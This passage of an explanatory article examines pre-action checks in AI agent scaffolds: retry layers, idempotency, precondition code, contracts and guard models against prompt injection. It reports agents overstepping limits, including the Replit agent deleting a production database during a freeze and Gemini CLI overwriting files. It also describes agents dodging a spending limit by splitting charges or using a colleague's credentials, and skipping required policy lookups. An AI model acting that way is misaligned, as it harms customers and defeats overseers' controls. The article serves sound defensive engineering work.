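# Checks before action in AI agent scaffolds, and whether they reduce harmful retries

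## How an agent acts, and how a retry does harm

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the model's requests. This software is usually called the scaffold, or harness. The model itself only produces text, so to send an email or charge a card, it writes a structured request called a tool call. The scaffold then runs the matching function and returns the result. A tool call's side effect is the lasting change it makes outside the model, such as the sent email or the charge.

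Tool calls fail fairly often, for example when a network drops a message, a service is overloaded, or a permission is missing. Retrying is often the right response, but a second attempt can also charge a customer twice, use up a budget on something that cannot work, or do damage that the first attempt would not have done. To guard against this, scaffold builders can write code that checks an action before running it, looks up what happened before repeating it, or makes repeats harmless. The code can also ask the model to reconsider, bring in a reviewer, or cap the number of attempts. Most experiments on these measures date from 2026 and use simulated services, so their results are only an indication of what would happen in a live business.

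### One turn of the loop

Take an agent with the task of charging a customer 400 dollars for an invoice and then emailing a receipt. The cycle in Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the Claude models, is typical:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a description of each available tool, and the transcript so far.
2. The model answers with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. Here it asks for a charge and gives the customer, the amount and the invoice number.
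3. The scaffold runs the tool. Before it does, a hook (a piece of the builder's own code that fires at this point) can change the call or block it.
4. The result joins the transcript and the cycle starts again. It ends when the model answers without a tool call.

The model can see what happens in the payment service only through the transcript. In GitHub's command-line agent, for instance, every model call includes the full history of earlier tool calls and results. Strands Agents, another agent framework, returns a failed tool's error to the model as a result, so that the model can recover or try an alternative, according to its *Agent Loop* documentation. The model can't see anything that happens inside step 3 unless it leaves a trace in the result.

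### Where a retry can start

The lowest level at which a retry can happen is the network client, the library that sends requests over the network. Some of these libraries retry by default. For example, the standard retry strategy in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) client libraries makes up to three attempts per request, with a growing and partly random delay between them.

The tool wrapper, one level up, is the code that turns a tool call into a request. A programmer who has seen a service fail occasionally may add a retry loop there. The agent runtime, above the wrapper, queues long jobs and restarts them after a crash. Cloudflare's *Retries*, for example, documents built-in retries for an agent's scheduled and queued tasks. A restart is risky when the runtime replays a step whose action had already gone through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this with 200 pairs of crash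 and replay. Each of the simpler runtimes repeated the side effect in 117 pairs. A fuller runtime, which among other things kept a ledger of actions and relied on the receiving service to recognise repeats, never repeated it.

Finally, the model can read an error in the transcript and call the tool again, and some frameworks prompt it to do so. The September 2026 version of Pydantic's *Retries*, which documents one such framework, listed a tool timeout among the events that send the model a retry message ending "Fix the errors and try again." That instruction is sensible for a malformed argument, but a charge that timed out may have gone through, in which case there is no error to fix and trying again could repeat the charge.

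Only this last kind of retry is certain to appear in the transcript, and the hidden kinds can do a lot of harm. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) injected faults into LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services. One condition added a wrapper that silently retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, as common client libraries do. Across four models, the share of faulted runs that finished the task without repeating any side effect fell from 72% to 50%. The runs were also faster and used fewer tokens (about 10,800 each, down from 15,500), and the agents still completed practically every task, so a builder who tracked only token use and completion would have seen an improvement.

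Each layer wraps the layers below it, so attempts multiply. Suppose the model calls the charge tool three times, the wrapper makes three attempts per call, and the client sends three requests per attempt. The payment service can then receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one intended charge. If the runtime also runs the whole step three times, the service can receive 81.

Engineers of large web services knew long before agents that retries multiply when several layers each retry. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a stack of five services, each trying three times, that multiplies the load on a failing database by 243. In Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, three layers turn a single click into 64 attempts, because each layer makes three retries after its first attempt, or four attempts in total. Some configuration settings count retries and others count attempts,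 so it's worth checking which one a setting uses.

These are worst cases, which occur only if every attempt fails or appears to fail. Clients often limit retries too. AWS's libraries, for example, keep a quota that stops further attempts when retries keep failing. Requests to the model provider can multiply separately. Pydantic describes an ordinary configuration that can send 18 of these requests for a single final answer and take up to 180 seconds of request time. These repeated requests use tokens and time, but they don't repeat actions such as charging a card.

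AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* repeats the standard advice to retry at only one level. This is hard to do in an agent because the model can still call the tool again, even if a builder sets the client, the wrapper and the runtime to a single attempt each.

### Why a timeout does not mean failure

Say the payment client waits ten seconds for an answer and none comes. The scaffold reports a timeout. At least three histories fit that report:

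- The request never reached the payment service, and nobody has paid anything.
- The service charged the card, and the network lost the confirmation on its way back.
- The request is still sitting in a queue, and the charge will go through a minute from now. This is a late commit.

A timeout is an ambiguous result because it shows only that the client stopped waiting, not whether the action took effect. Some server errors are just as ambiguous, because a service can carry out a request and then fail while composing its reply.

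Builders deliberately accept some misleading timeouts. AWS describes choosing a tolerable rate, such as 0.1%, and setting the time limit at the matching percentile of the service's response times. At that rate, agents that make 10,000 writes a day would see about ten timeouts a day from a healthy service. Late commits can also result from ordinary server overload. Google gives the example of a request with a ten-second deadline that spends eleven seconds in an overloaded server's queue. Unless the server checks the deadline, it does the work anyway, after the client has timed out.

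If the payment service takes twelve seconds per charge that day and the client waits only ten, all 27 requests time out, and each one can still charge the card.

However capable a model is, it cannot tell from a timeout error whether the write went through. Li compared pairs of runs that were identical except for whether the timed-out write had succeeded. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of the pairs. When both runs had the same outcome for the write, the first moves matched in 82% of pairs, so the agents were evidently not picking up any hidden clue.

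Giving up isn't safe either. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score each recovery decision against three possible histories: the original request failed for good, is still running, or has finished without being visible yet. A plain retry gives the right outcome in the first history and a duplicate in the other two. Leaving the matter alone gives one effect in the last two and none in the first, where the customer never gets charged. (The benchmark weights the three equally, which is a choice of design and no estimate of how often each occurs.)

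Some errors make it clear that the action did not happen, such as an error for a wrong field name or one telling the client that it has sent too many requests and should try again later. Li found duplicates in only 0.4% of runs with explicit faults of this sort.

### Idempotence, delivery and delayed visibility

The vocabulary for all this comes from distributed systems, the branch of computing that deals with programs cooperating over a network.

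An action is idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but charging 400 dollars is not. According to a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, the HTTP requests GET, PUT and DELETE are idempotent, while POST and PATCH are not. Tools that create, send or charge something usually behave like POST. A service can make even a charge safe to repeat if it accepts an idempotency key, an identifier that lets it recognise the second request as a copy of the first. Idempotence only covers repeats with no other change in between. If a colleague reopens the invoice and a delayed repeat of the "mark as paid" request then arrives, it undoes the colleague's change.

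A system that resends a message until it receives an acknowledgement offers at-least-once delivery, so no message is lost but some arrive twice. A payment must be charged exactly once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes the practical way to achieve this, which is to combine resending with a receiver on which repeats have no further effect. Duplicates can also come from the transport between agent and service, which can deliver one request twice while the agent sees an ordinary success. This fault is known as redelivery, and a check that runs only after an error won't catch it.

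Delayed visibility means that a write has taken effect but does not yet show up in queries. Many services keep several copies of their data and update them one after another, so a query may reach an outdated copy. In LIMBO's simulated mail service, the search of sent messages lags by two minutes. An agent that sends the receipt, gets a timeout and searches straight away will find nothing, even though the customer already has the email. A late commit also produces an empty search, but because the email has not gone out yet. Both are a problem for scaffolds that rely on read-backs, the queries that check whether an action took effect.

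### What harm a retry does

The most direct harm is a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, email, or deployment. Mansoor and colleagues point out that methods for revising a model's plan after a failure don't help here, because the plan was fine and the action may already have succeeded. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still out of pocket for a while. Ordinary success scores can miss duplicates. In one of Mansoor and colleagues' simulated tasks, an agent had to record an invoice while the simulator injected frequent faults. When instructed to retry directly after errors, the agent reached the correct final state in 96% of 25 runs but repeated a side effect in 76% of them.

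In a futile loop, the agent repeats an action that cannot succeed. This does no such damage to the customer's account, but each attempt adds cost without adding information. Missing permissions are the classic case. AWS's client libraries never retry authorisation errors or invalid requests, since the same request would get the same answer, but that rule applies only to the client, and a model can still request the charge turn after turn. The cost grows faster than the number of attempts, because every model call processes the whole transcript again. If each failed attempt adds *k* tokens, then *n* attempts in a row add *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of reprocessed failures. With 500 tokens per failure and 20 attempts, that comes to 95,000 tokens, although providers' caching can make the reprocessing cheaper. Retries may also harm other users of the service. In Google's example, a server that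 can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. Retries of the rejected requests then raise the load by another 100 requests a second, every second, until the server may crash.

The third harm is the damaging substitute, an action the model tries in place of the one that failed, with worse consequences. Suppose the payment service refuses the charge because the agent may not bill more than 300 dollars at a time. The agent could get the money and defeat the limit by making two charges of 200 dollars or by using a colleague's saved credentials. Agents are useful mostly because they can try another way, and Anthropic notes that after a denied tool call Claude typically attempts a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. But from inside the loop, working around a spending limit looks much like working around a broken search. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and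 colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports one study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The exact figures from a single study may not carry over, but the result suggests that refusing one unsafe action can lead an agent to try another. A rule against identical repeats won't catch a substitute, because each substitute is a new call.

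Each of the measures below acts at a particular moment in the life of an action.

| Moment | Measure | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Code checks the facts the action depends on | Futile loop, damaging substitute |
| Before the action | A model or a person reviews it | Damaging substitute |
| Before the action, with effect on any later repeat | The scaffold attaches an idempotency key | Duplicate effect |
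| After an ambiguous result | The scaffold or the model reads back before retrying | Duplicate effect |
| After a clear failure | The scaffold asks the model to reflect on the error | Futile loop |
| After repeated failures | The scaffold caps attempts or detects a loop | Futile loop |

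## Checking preconditions in code before an action runs

A precondition is a fact that must be true before an action can validly run. For example, before an agent charges a customer for an invoice, the invoice must exist and still be unpaid. A precondition check is ordinary code in the scaffold's hook that tests these facts without a second model. If the check blocks a call, it returns the reason to the model.

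### What the code looks at

For the 400-dollar charge, the check could look like this:

```python
def check_charge(call, transcript):
    # The arguments parse
    amount = parse_dollars(call.amount)
    if amount is None or amount <= 0:
        return refuse("amount must be a positive number of dollars")

    # The target exists
    invoice = billing.get_invoice(call.invoice_id)
    if invoice is None:
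        return refuse("no invoice with this number")

    # The state is as expected
    if invoice.status != "open":
        return refuse(f"invoice is {invoice.status}, not open")
    if invoice.customer != call.customer or invoice.amount_due != amount:
        return refuse("customer or amount does not match the invoice")

    # The agent has made the required read
    if not transcript.contains("get_billing_terms", call.customer):
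        return refuse("read the customer's billing terms first")

    return allow()
```

This code's only request to another service is a read, so running the check twice does no harm. The builder still has to decide what the code should do if the billing service doesn't respond, and for a charge, the safer default is to refuse.

Checking preconditions in code stops some harmful retries. It blocks a second charge for an invoice already marked as paid, and it blocks a call with an invented invoice number before the call reaches the payment service. But if the first charge timed out and the invoice is still marked as open, the second charge passes the check. Preventing that requires a read-back or an idempotency key.

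Even a simple check that a target exists can prevent data loss. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, reported that Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, had destroyed his files while moving them to a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and the later moves overwrote all but one file. (On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so the next move can replace it.) One line of code before each move, testing that the destination is an existing folder, would have stopped the first move.

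The same month, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the production system. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that its owner later recovered the data by hand. The agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but an instruction leaves the decision with the model. A state check in code would have blocked the deletion by looking up whether a freeze was on and which database the command would change, then refusing any write to production during a freeze. Replit's remedies included automatically separating development and production databases.

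### Shell commands: how many errors a check catches

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of such checks. Its first half covers shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to run programs. The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. Of these, 1,986 are valid examples from a hand-maintained collection. Althoubi made the rest by breaking commands in four ways, with 1,986 of each: a nonexistent program, malformed syntax, an invalid long option, or an invalid short option.

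The checker runs three tests. It has the shell parse the command without executing it, checks whether the program is installed, and compares the command's options with a list extracted from the tool's help text. Together the tests caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. A check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds once the tool's option list was in memory, although building that list could take almost three seconds the first time.

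The syntax and program tests flagged no valid commands and caught half of the invalid ones, because they detect two of the benchmark's four kinds of error. Their perfect detection of those two kinds is unsurprising, since Althoubi used the same two utilities to confirm the errors. The more useful finding for a builder is that these tests hardly ever refuse a valid command, though the program lookup misses aliases and shell functions, and the parser rejects incomplete fragments.

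All 198 false alarms came from the option test, which flagged real options that the extraction from the help text had missed. Any check that compares a call with an incomplete list can wrongly flag valid calls in this way. For example, a charge check that relied on last night's copy of the customer list would refuse every customer who signed up this morning.

When the evidence is unclear, a check can abstain and let the action through. Althoubi's checker does this for options with one dash and several letters, such as `-xzf`, because help texts often don't make clear whether these are single options or bundles. Abstaining reduced false alarms to 7.0% and left detection at 95.8%, but none of the benchmark's invalid commands had this form, so abstaining could not have lowered detection. If a real agent invented such an option, the check would let it through.

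### Why most alarms may be false

Four in five of the benchmark's commands were invalid. A working agent's commands are mostly valid, so a larger share of the checker's alarms would be false. If 2% of an agent's commands are invalid, 10,000 commands include 200 invalid ones, of which the checker flags about 192, and 9,800 valid ones, of which it flags 686. Only 192 of the 878 alarms, or about 22%, are correct.

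If *p* is the share of invalid commands, *r* the share of those that the check catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With Althoubi's figures, about 6.8% of commands would have to be invalid for even half of the alarms to be correct. The study doesn't establish the real share of invalid commands. Its only sample of commands from a model was 42 from a version of Claude, all valid, which is compatible with any share up to about 7%.

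The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the length of the task. If each valid command had an independent 7% chance of triggering a false alarm, an agent running 20 valid commands would get at least one in 77% of tasks.

Althoubi uses a two-tier gate in which the syntax and program tests can block a command, while the option test only attaches a warning. This removes nearly all false blocks, but a command with a suspicious option still runs. That seems fine for listing files, but a builder might prefer to accept the false blocks when the command deletes files.

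### Code edits: when the target has moved

The second half of the study looks at edits to code files, where a wrong edit often produces no error. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, determined the correct result of each in advance, and then altered the information about where the edit belonged. These alterations imitate what happens when someone adds or removes lines further up the file, or changes the indentation, after the agent has read the file but before its edit arrives.

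| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly after a disturbance | Applied wrongly without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Unified diff (changed lines with their surroundings) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Closest match to a quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The rows pool somewhat different disturbances, since not every disturbance applies to every format, but the contrast is too large for that to explain. After a shift of a single line, edits by line number corrupted the file in 99.1% of trials. An edit that quotes the old code usually fails to match after a change, and the agent then gets an error it can act on. Naming the function to replace isn't safe either, because some files contain several functions with the same name. Those edits replaced the wrong function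 in 12.7% of trials with no disturbance.

Closest-match editing looks like a good compromise only for edits to one place in a file. When an edit touched several places, each quotation was shorter, and the share of silent errors rose to 39.3%.

Althoubi's proposed tool, Robust-Apply, rejects an edit if its quotation is too short. Otherwise, it looks for a unique match, first exactly and then ignoring spacing. If it finds no unique match, it accepts an approximate one only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 higher than the next-best match's. It made one silent error across 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of disturbed edits to a single place, while closest match applied 98%.

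For every 1,000 such edits, Robust-Apply refuses about 470 that closest match would have applied correctly and avoids about 23 silent corruptions, or about 20 refusals per corruption avoided. This seems a good trade for anything without thorough tests, because after a refusal the agent typically just has to reread the file and write a new edit, while a silent corruption can go unnoticed for weeks. These extra refusals also occur only when something has changed. Robust-Apply lost nothing on undisturbed edits that quote their target.

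### Checks the agent skipped and got away with

The last test in the charge example, that the agent has read the billing terms, guards against a failure that ordinary evaluations miss, in which an agent skips a necessary lookup but happens to reach the correct result. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counted such cases in a simulated airline's customer service, where six models each attempted 50 tasks four times. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancelled without looking up the date, which gives the correct result if the customer is telling the truth.

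In between 8% and 17% of runs where the agent made a state-changing call, it reached the correct outcome but skipped a check that the policy required. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, at 17.3%. The most commonly skipped check was confirming that a new flight was available before moving a passenger onto it.

Rabinovich and colleagues found these cases with ToolGuard, an earlier framework in which a language model translates a written policy into guard code ahead of time. The guards then run without a model. The cancellation guard fetches the booking itself and compares the booking's date with the current time.

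Fetching the fact, as the charge example does, is generally better than searching the transcript for an earlier read. It takes an extra query, but the answer is fresh, and the guard doesn't block an agent that learned the same thing another way, such as finding out which flights are available from a flight search instead of a status lookup. The researchers were examining past transcripts, so they had to handle such equivalents, and they had two models write code to recognise them. On about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, the code from Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes. Only 35% to 41% of the alarms raised by the code from GPT-5.1-Codex were right. Guard code written by a model therefore needs testing on labelled examples before it blocks anything.

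The study covers a single benchmark, and it applied the guards only after the runs had finished. It shows how often a guard would have had something to enforce, but not how agents behave when a guard blocks an action.

### Contracts for many tools

Writing a separate checking function for every tool soon becomes tedious. A contract instead lists a tool's preconditions and postconditions in a form that one general checker can evaluate. The notation comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for reasoning about programs, in which {*P*} *t* {*Q*} means that if *P* holds before *t* runs, *Q* holds afterwards.

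*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold built around such contracts. The scaffold keeps a table of facts established by earlier tool results. When the model needs a tool, the scaffold rules out every candidate whose *P* is false according to the table, runs one of the others, and tests the result against *Q*. It adds the result to the table if it passes and discards it if it fails.

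On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real-world tools, these contracts rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% afterwards. Invented values and identifiers were the largest group of rejections beforehand, at 8.4% of calls. Another 5.1% had the wrong format, and 4.1% came before a step they depended on. With GPT-5.2 as the model, success on the benchmark was as follows:

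| Contract tests in use | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 37.6% |
| Preconditions only | 46.2% |
| Postconditions only | 52.5% |
| Both | 57.0% |

On a second benchmark, ToolBench, the average number of tool calls per task fell from 6.78 to 4.21. Part of that drop probably came from fewer futile retries, though the experiment didn't count them separately. It also didn't count false blocks, but since success rose, the refusals must have helped more than they hurt.

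This design discards failed results, which is harmless after a search but risky for tools with side effects. If a charge returns an empty reply, the payment may have gone through, but the table has no record of it and the precondition for charging still appears to hold. A builder who borrows the design should record the outcome as unknown and block further charges until the payment's status is confirmed.

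The contracts also have to be written, either by hand or by a language model. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer contracts for 100 synthetic tools, then used the contracts to decide which tools the agent could see at each step. With all 100 tools visible, agents completed 77.5% of 102 tasks and used about 26,200 tokens per task. They completed 99.0% with hand-written contracts and 98.0% with inferred ones, using about 2,500 tokens per task in both cases.

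Those inferred contracts drew on records of successful runs as well as documentation. With documentation alone, the filter did much worse, showing the right tool in only 84.1% of steps and no tool at all in 7.8%. Several models, for example, identified the output of a calendar search as a list of events but missed that the next tool needed an event's identifier. The records came from the benchmark's own solutions, so a company's messy logs would probably help less. Dantas and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from another benchmark, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A person should read an inferred contract before a scaffold uses it to refuse calls.

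### When there is only a screen to look at

An agent that operates a desktop by clicking may have only a picture of the screen, with no invoice record to query. For this setting, *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the code check with a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The agents run a saved script for a recurring task. Before each click, keystroke or other change, the model receives the task, the planned step, the current screen and the steps so far, and outputs whether the step should run now.

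The scaffold blocks the step if the probability that the model gives to "no" reaches a threshold, rather than relying on the yes-or-no answer itself. To set the threshold, a builder first runs the verifier without letting it block anything, and counts how many successful runs each threshold would have interrupted. The builder then picks the lowest threshold that keeps this number within an acceptable limit.

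At a threshold of 0.78, one verifier model interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs, but it let through 17 of the 24 steps it should have blocked. Another let through only 6 of the 24, but interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs, depending on the setting. Twenty-four steps is a small sample, so the miss rates are rough. The median check took about 1.5 seconds, roughly 600 times as long as Althoubi's command check.

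Suh and colleagues consider a wrong block worse than a wrong pass, provided that separate safeguards cover the dangerous actions. Althoubi takes the opposite view. I think both can be right for their own setting, because the harm of a wrong block depends on what happens next. Althoubi has in mind an agent that reads the refusal and tries again, which uses up a step. In Suh and colleagues' desktop setting, a block halts a script that was supposed to run unattended, and an agent or a person has to take over.

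### The gap between the check and the action

A check only shows what was true when it ran. After the scaffold confirms that an invoice is open, a colleague can mark it as paid, or a second agent can start charging for it. Line-number edits fail for the same reason when the file changes after the agent reads it. Running the check immediately before the action shortens the gap but can't remove it, because the check and the action are still separate requests.

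A conditional write closes the gap by having the service itself make the final test. Each record carries a version number that goes up with every change. For the invoice, it works like this:

1. The scaffold reads the invoice and finds that it is open, at version 7.
2. It runs its precondition checks on what it has read.
3. It asks the service to set the status to "charging", on condition that the version is still 7.
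4. The service compares the versions and makes the change in one indivisible step. If the version is still 7, the invoice becomes "charging" at version 8. Otherwise nothing changes and the service reports a conflict.

In a database this takes one statement:

```sql
UPDATE invoices
SET status = 'charging', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 1042 AND version = 7;
```

If the update changes no rows, the invoice has changed since the scaffold read it. When two agents have both read version 7, only one of them can claim the invoice. If the winning request is delivered again, it does nothing because the invoice is already at version 8. Some web services support the same check over HTTP. The service sends a version tag, called an ETag, with the record, and the client returns it in an `If-Match` header with the update. An edit that quotes the code it replaces gives similar protection, provided nothing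 else can change the file between the match and the write.

Retries can undo this protection if a wrapper just fetches the new version number and resends the update, which overwrites whatever the other party did. After a conflict, the scaffold has to read the record again and repeat all its checks. An agent can also misread a conflict. If the service made the change but its reply got lost, the agent's second attempt conflicts with its own first one. Storing in the record which run made the last change helps the agent recognize this.

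The version number also protects only its own record. Another company processes the card payment, and its systems don't have the version number. Claiming the invoice first keeps other agents from charging for it, as long as they follow the same procedure. But if the agent crashes after claiming the invoice and before the charge finishes, the invoice stays at "charging" until someone finds out whether the customer has paid.

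### Valid actions can still be unwise

All these checks test whether an action is valid, but a valid action can still be a serious mistake. Althoubi states explicitly that a well-formed command with a harmful effect passes. For example, a command to delete the wrong folder would pass because it parses and the folder exists.

The charge check at the start of this section has the same limit. It would refuse two 200-dollar charges meant to dodge the spending limit, since neither amount matches the invoice. But it would allow a charge made with a colleague's saved login, because the code doesn't check credentials, and the builder can add checks only for workarounds they think of. Dantas and colleagues report that runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65% in one study of household agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Judging whether a valid action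 is sensible requires a second model or a person, and either takes far longer per action than the few milliseconds needed to run the code.

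## Choosing which actions a model or a person should review

A second model typically takes about a second to review an action, and a person can take minutes. Few agents can wait that long before every tool call, so the builder has to choose which calls get a review. The choice depends mostly on what the tool can do and how much harm a mistake with it would do.

### Sorting tools by what they can do

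A builder can sort most tools by asking whether the tool only reads, whether a repeated call has any further effect, whether it destroys data, and whether someone can undo it. For the billing agent, the answers look like this:

| Tool | Only reads | Safe to repeat | Destroys data | Can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing to undo |
| Mark an invoice as paid | No | Yes, if nothing else changed | Overwrites the old status | Yes |
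| Charge a card | No | No | No | Partly, by a refund |
| Email a receipt | No | No | No | No |
| Delete a customer record | No | Yes | Yes | Only from a backup |

A tool can be dangerous to run the first time but safe to repeat, or the reverse. Repeating a deletion is harmless, for example, but the first deletion may be a disaster. With a charge, the repeat usually does the damage.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Since March 2025 it has let the author of a tool attach four labels, called annotations:

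- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may destroy or overwrite something. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint`: the tool is idempotent. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside parties or content, such as the web. The default is true.

If a tool's author leaves the labels out, the scaffold should default to the cautious assumption that the tool writes, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. None of the four labels covers whether an action can be undone, so the builder has to record that separately.

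Nuxt, a web framework with a toolkit for MCP, gives example settings for common tools. It labels a tool that creates records as neither destructive nor idempotent, and one that deletes records as both. Charging a customer resembles creating a record, so a developer could correctly label a payment tool non-destructive. A scaffold that reviewed only destructive tools would then let a second charge through. To catch duplicates, the scaffold also has to check `idempotentHint`.

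All four labels are only hints, because the tool's author writes them and the protocol doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. An author might label a tool read-only because it mostly reads, and a malicious author might use the same label to avoid a review. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. A reasonable compromise is to use untrusted labels only to add reviews.

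Labels also work poorly for general-purpose tools. The same shell tool can list a folder or erase it, so the scaffold has to check the command. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that classifies each call mainly by its arguments and only then by the tool's name. The gateway uses fixed patterns and has a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack.

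Blocking every tool that writes would remove the need to choose which actions to review, but most agents need some of those tools to do their work. In one test in *LEANGUARD* (2026), a read-only deployment also stopped legitimate writes, and the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful and *H* the size of the harm. The expected harm from running the action without a review is *q*·*H*.

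A review adds its own cost *c* every time. It catches a share *d* of harmful actions, so the remaining expected harm is *q*·(1 − *d*)·*H*. It also wrongly blocks a share *f* of valid actions, and each false block costs *B*, for example in lost work or a delayed payment. The expected cost with a review is therefore

*c* + *q*·(1 − *d*)·*H* + (1 − *q*)·*f*·*B*.

The review pays if this is less than *q*·*H*, which simplifies to

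***q*·*d*·*H* > *c* + (1 − *q*)·*f*·*B*.**

Suppose one action in 200 is harmful (*q* = 0.005), and a reviewing model catches 80% of harmful actions (*d* = 0.8) but wrongly blocks 5% of valid ones. Each review costs 2 cents and each wrongly blocked action costs 5 dollars. The right-hand side, the expected cost per review, is then 0.02 + 0.995 × 0.05 × 5, or about 27 cents. Review is worthwhile if a harmful action costs more than about 67 dollars. It prevents 8 dollars of expected harm per action reviewed if a harmful action costs 2,000 dollars, but only 8 cents if it costs 20 dollars.

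False blocks account for 25 of those 27 cents. A cheaper reviewing model would therefore hardly lower the break-even point, but halving the false-block rate would lower it from 67 to 36 dollars. An agent may try another way to get the same result after a refusal, so *d* should include only the harm that a review prevents.

The chance of harm can also change sharply within a task. A first charge might have a 0.5% chance of being wrong. If it times out and past records suggest that 30% of such charges went through, an immediate second charge has a 30% chance of being a duplicate. With the other numbers unchanged, reviewing the second charge would be worth the cost if the harm from a duplicate exceeded about 81 cents. But this assumes that the review detects 80% of duplicates, which is unlikely for a reviewing model because it generally can't determine whether the first charge succeeded. For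 this kind of retry, looking up the payment's status is usually a better use of the money.

Some reviewing models output a probability *p* that an action is harmful. If the harm would cost *H* and a false block would cost *B*, blocking is cheaper on average when *p*·*H* exceeds (1 − *p*)·*B*, which is when *p* is above *B*/(*B* + *H*). If a false block costs 5 dollars, the threshold is 20% for a 20-dollar harm and about 0.25% for a 2,000-dollar harm. A single threshold for all tools would be far too strict for some and too lax for others. The probabilities also need to be well calibrated, which is hard to confirm for values as low as 0.25%.

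### Spending a limited review budget

A builder's fixed budget may not cover every review whose benefit exceeds its cost. A sensible approach is to rank actions by the net benefit of review per dollar, then review them in that order until the budget runs out.

*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) tests a controller that uses more computation where the model is uncertain and where the controller estimates that extra checking would improve reliability most. With GPT-5 and GPT-4o on mathematics, code generation, and questions that require several facts, it matched the reliability of baselines, including one that checked everything, with less computation and comparable accuracy. A wrong answer in these reasoning tasks has no side effects, so uncertainty is a good enough guide to where a check is useful. But an agent's decision to delete a database should be reviewed even if the agent is confident,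 because the possible harm is large.

*Safe Under Budget?* examines web agents in simulated environments when the budget for checks is too small. With too few checks available, a small 7-billion-parameter model sometimes completed tasks with unsafe side effects. The scaffold would be safer if it reserved part of the budget for checking the most dangerous tools and refused to run those tools once the budget ran out.

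### What reviewing models stopped in experiments

Most experiments with reviewing models involve attacks. In some, the user makes a malicious request. In others, the user's request is legitimate, but someone has planted instructions in a web page, email or tool result that the agent reads (prompt injection).

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to review each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard uses the interaction history to assess whether the user's request is harmful, whether the planned call stems from an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe. If TS-Guard flags the call, the agent receives the analysis and can revise the call.

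Mou and colleagues report that this reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average and improved the completion of legitimate tasks under prompt injection by about 10%. Their detailed results cover two agents, based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, each under three attack conditions. Across these six combinations, the average share of successful attacks fell from about 70% without the guard to 5% with it. This is a relative reduction of more than 90%, so the reported 65% appears to be in percentage points. The completion of legitimate tasks rose from about 33% to 40% on average, with gains ranging from almost zero to 16 percentage points. A check took 1.36 seconds.

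In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of simulated runs that are identical until one takes a risky step and the other doesn't. The training data also include harmless uses of the same tools, so that the model doesn't learn to flag an action just because of the tool's name. Their main tests compared a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B agent with the guard to the same agent without one.

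| Benchmark | Attack measure, no guard | Attack measure, StepGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, no guard | Legitimate tasks completed, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (injected instructions) | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn (injected instructions) | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm (malicious requests) | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

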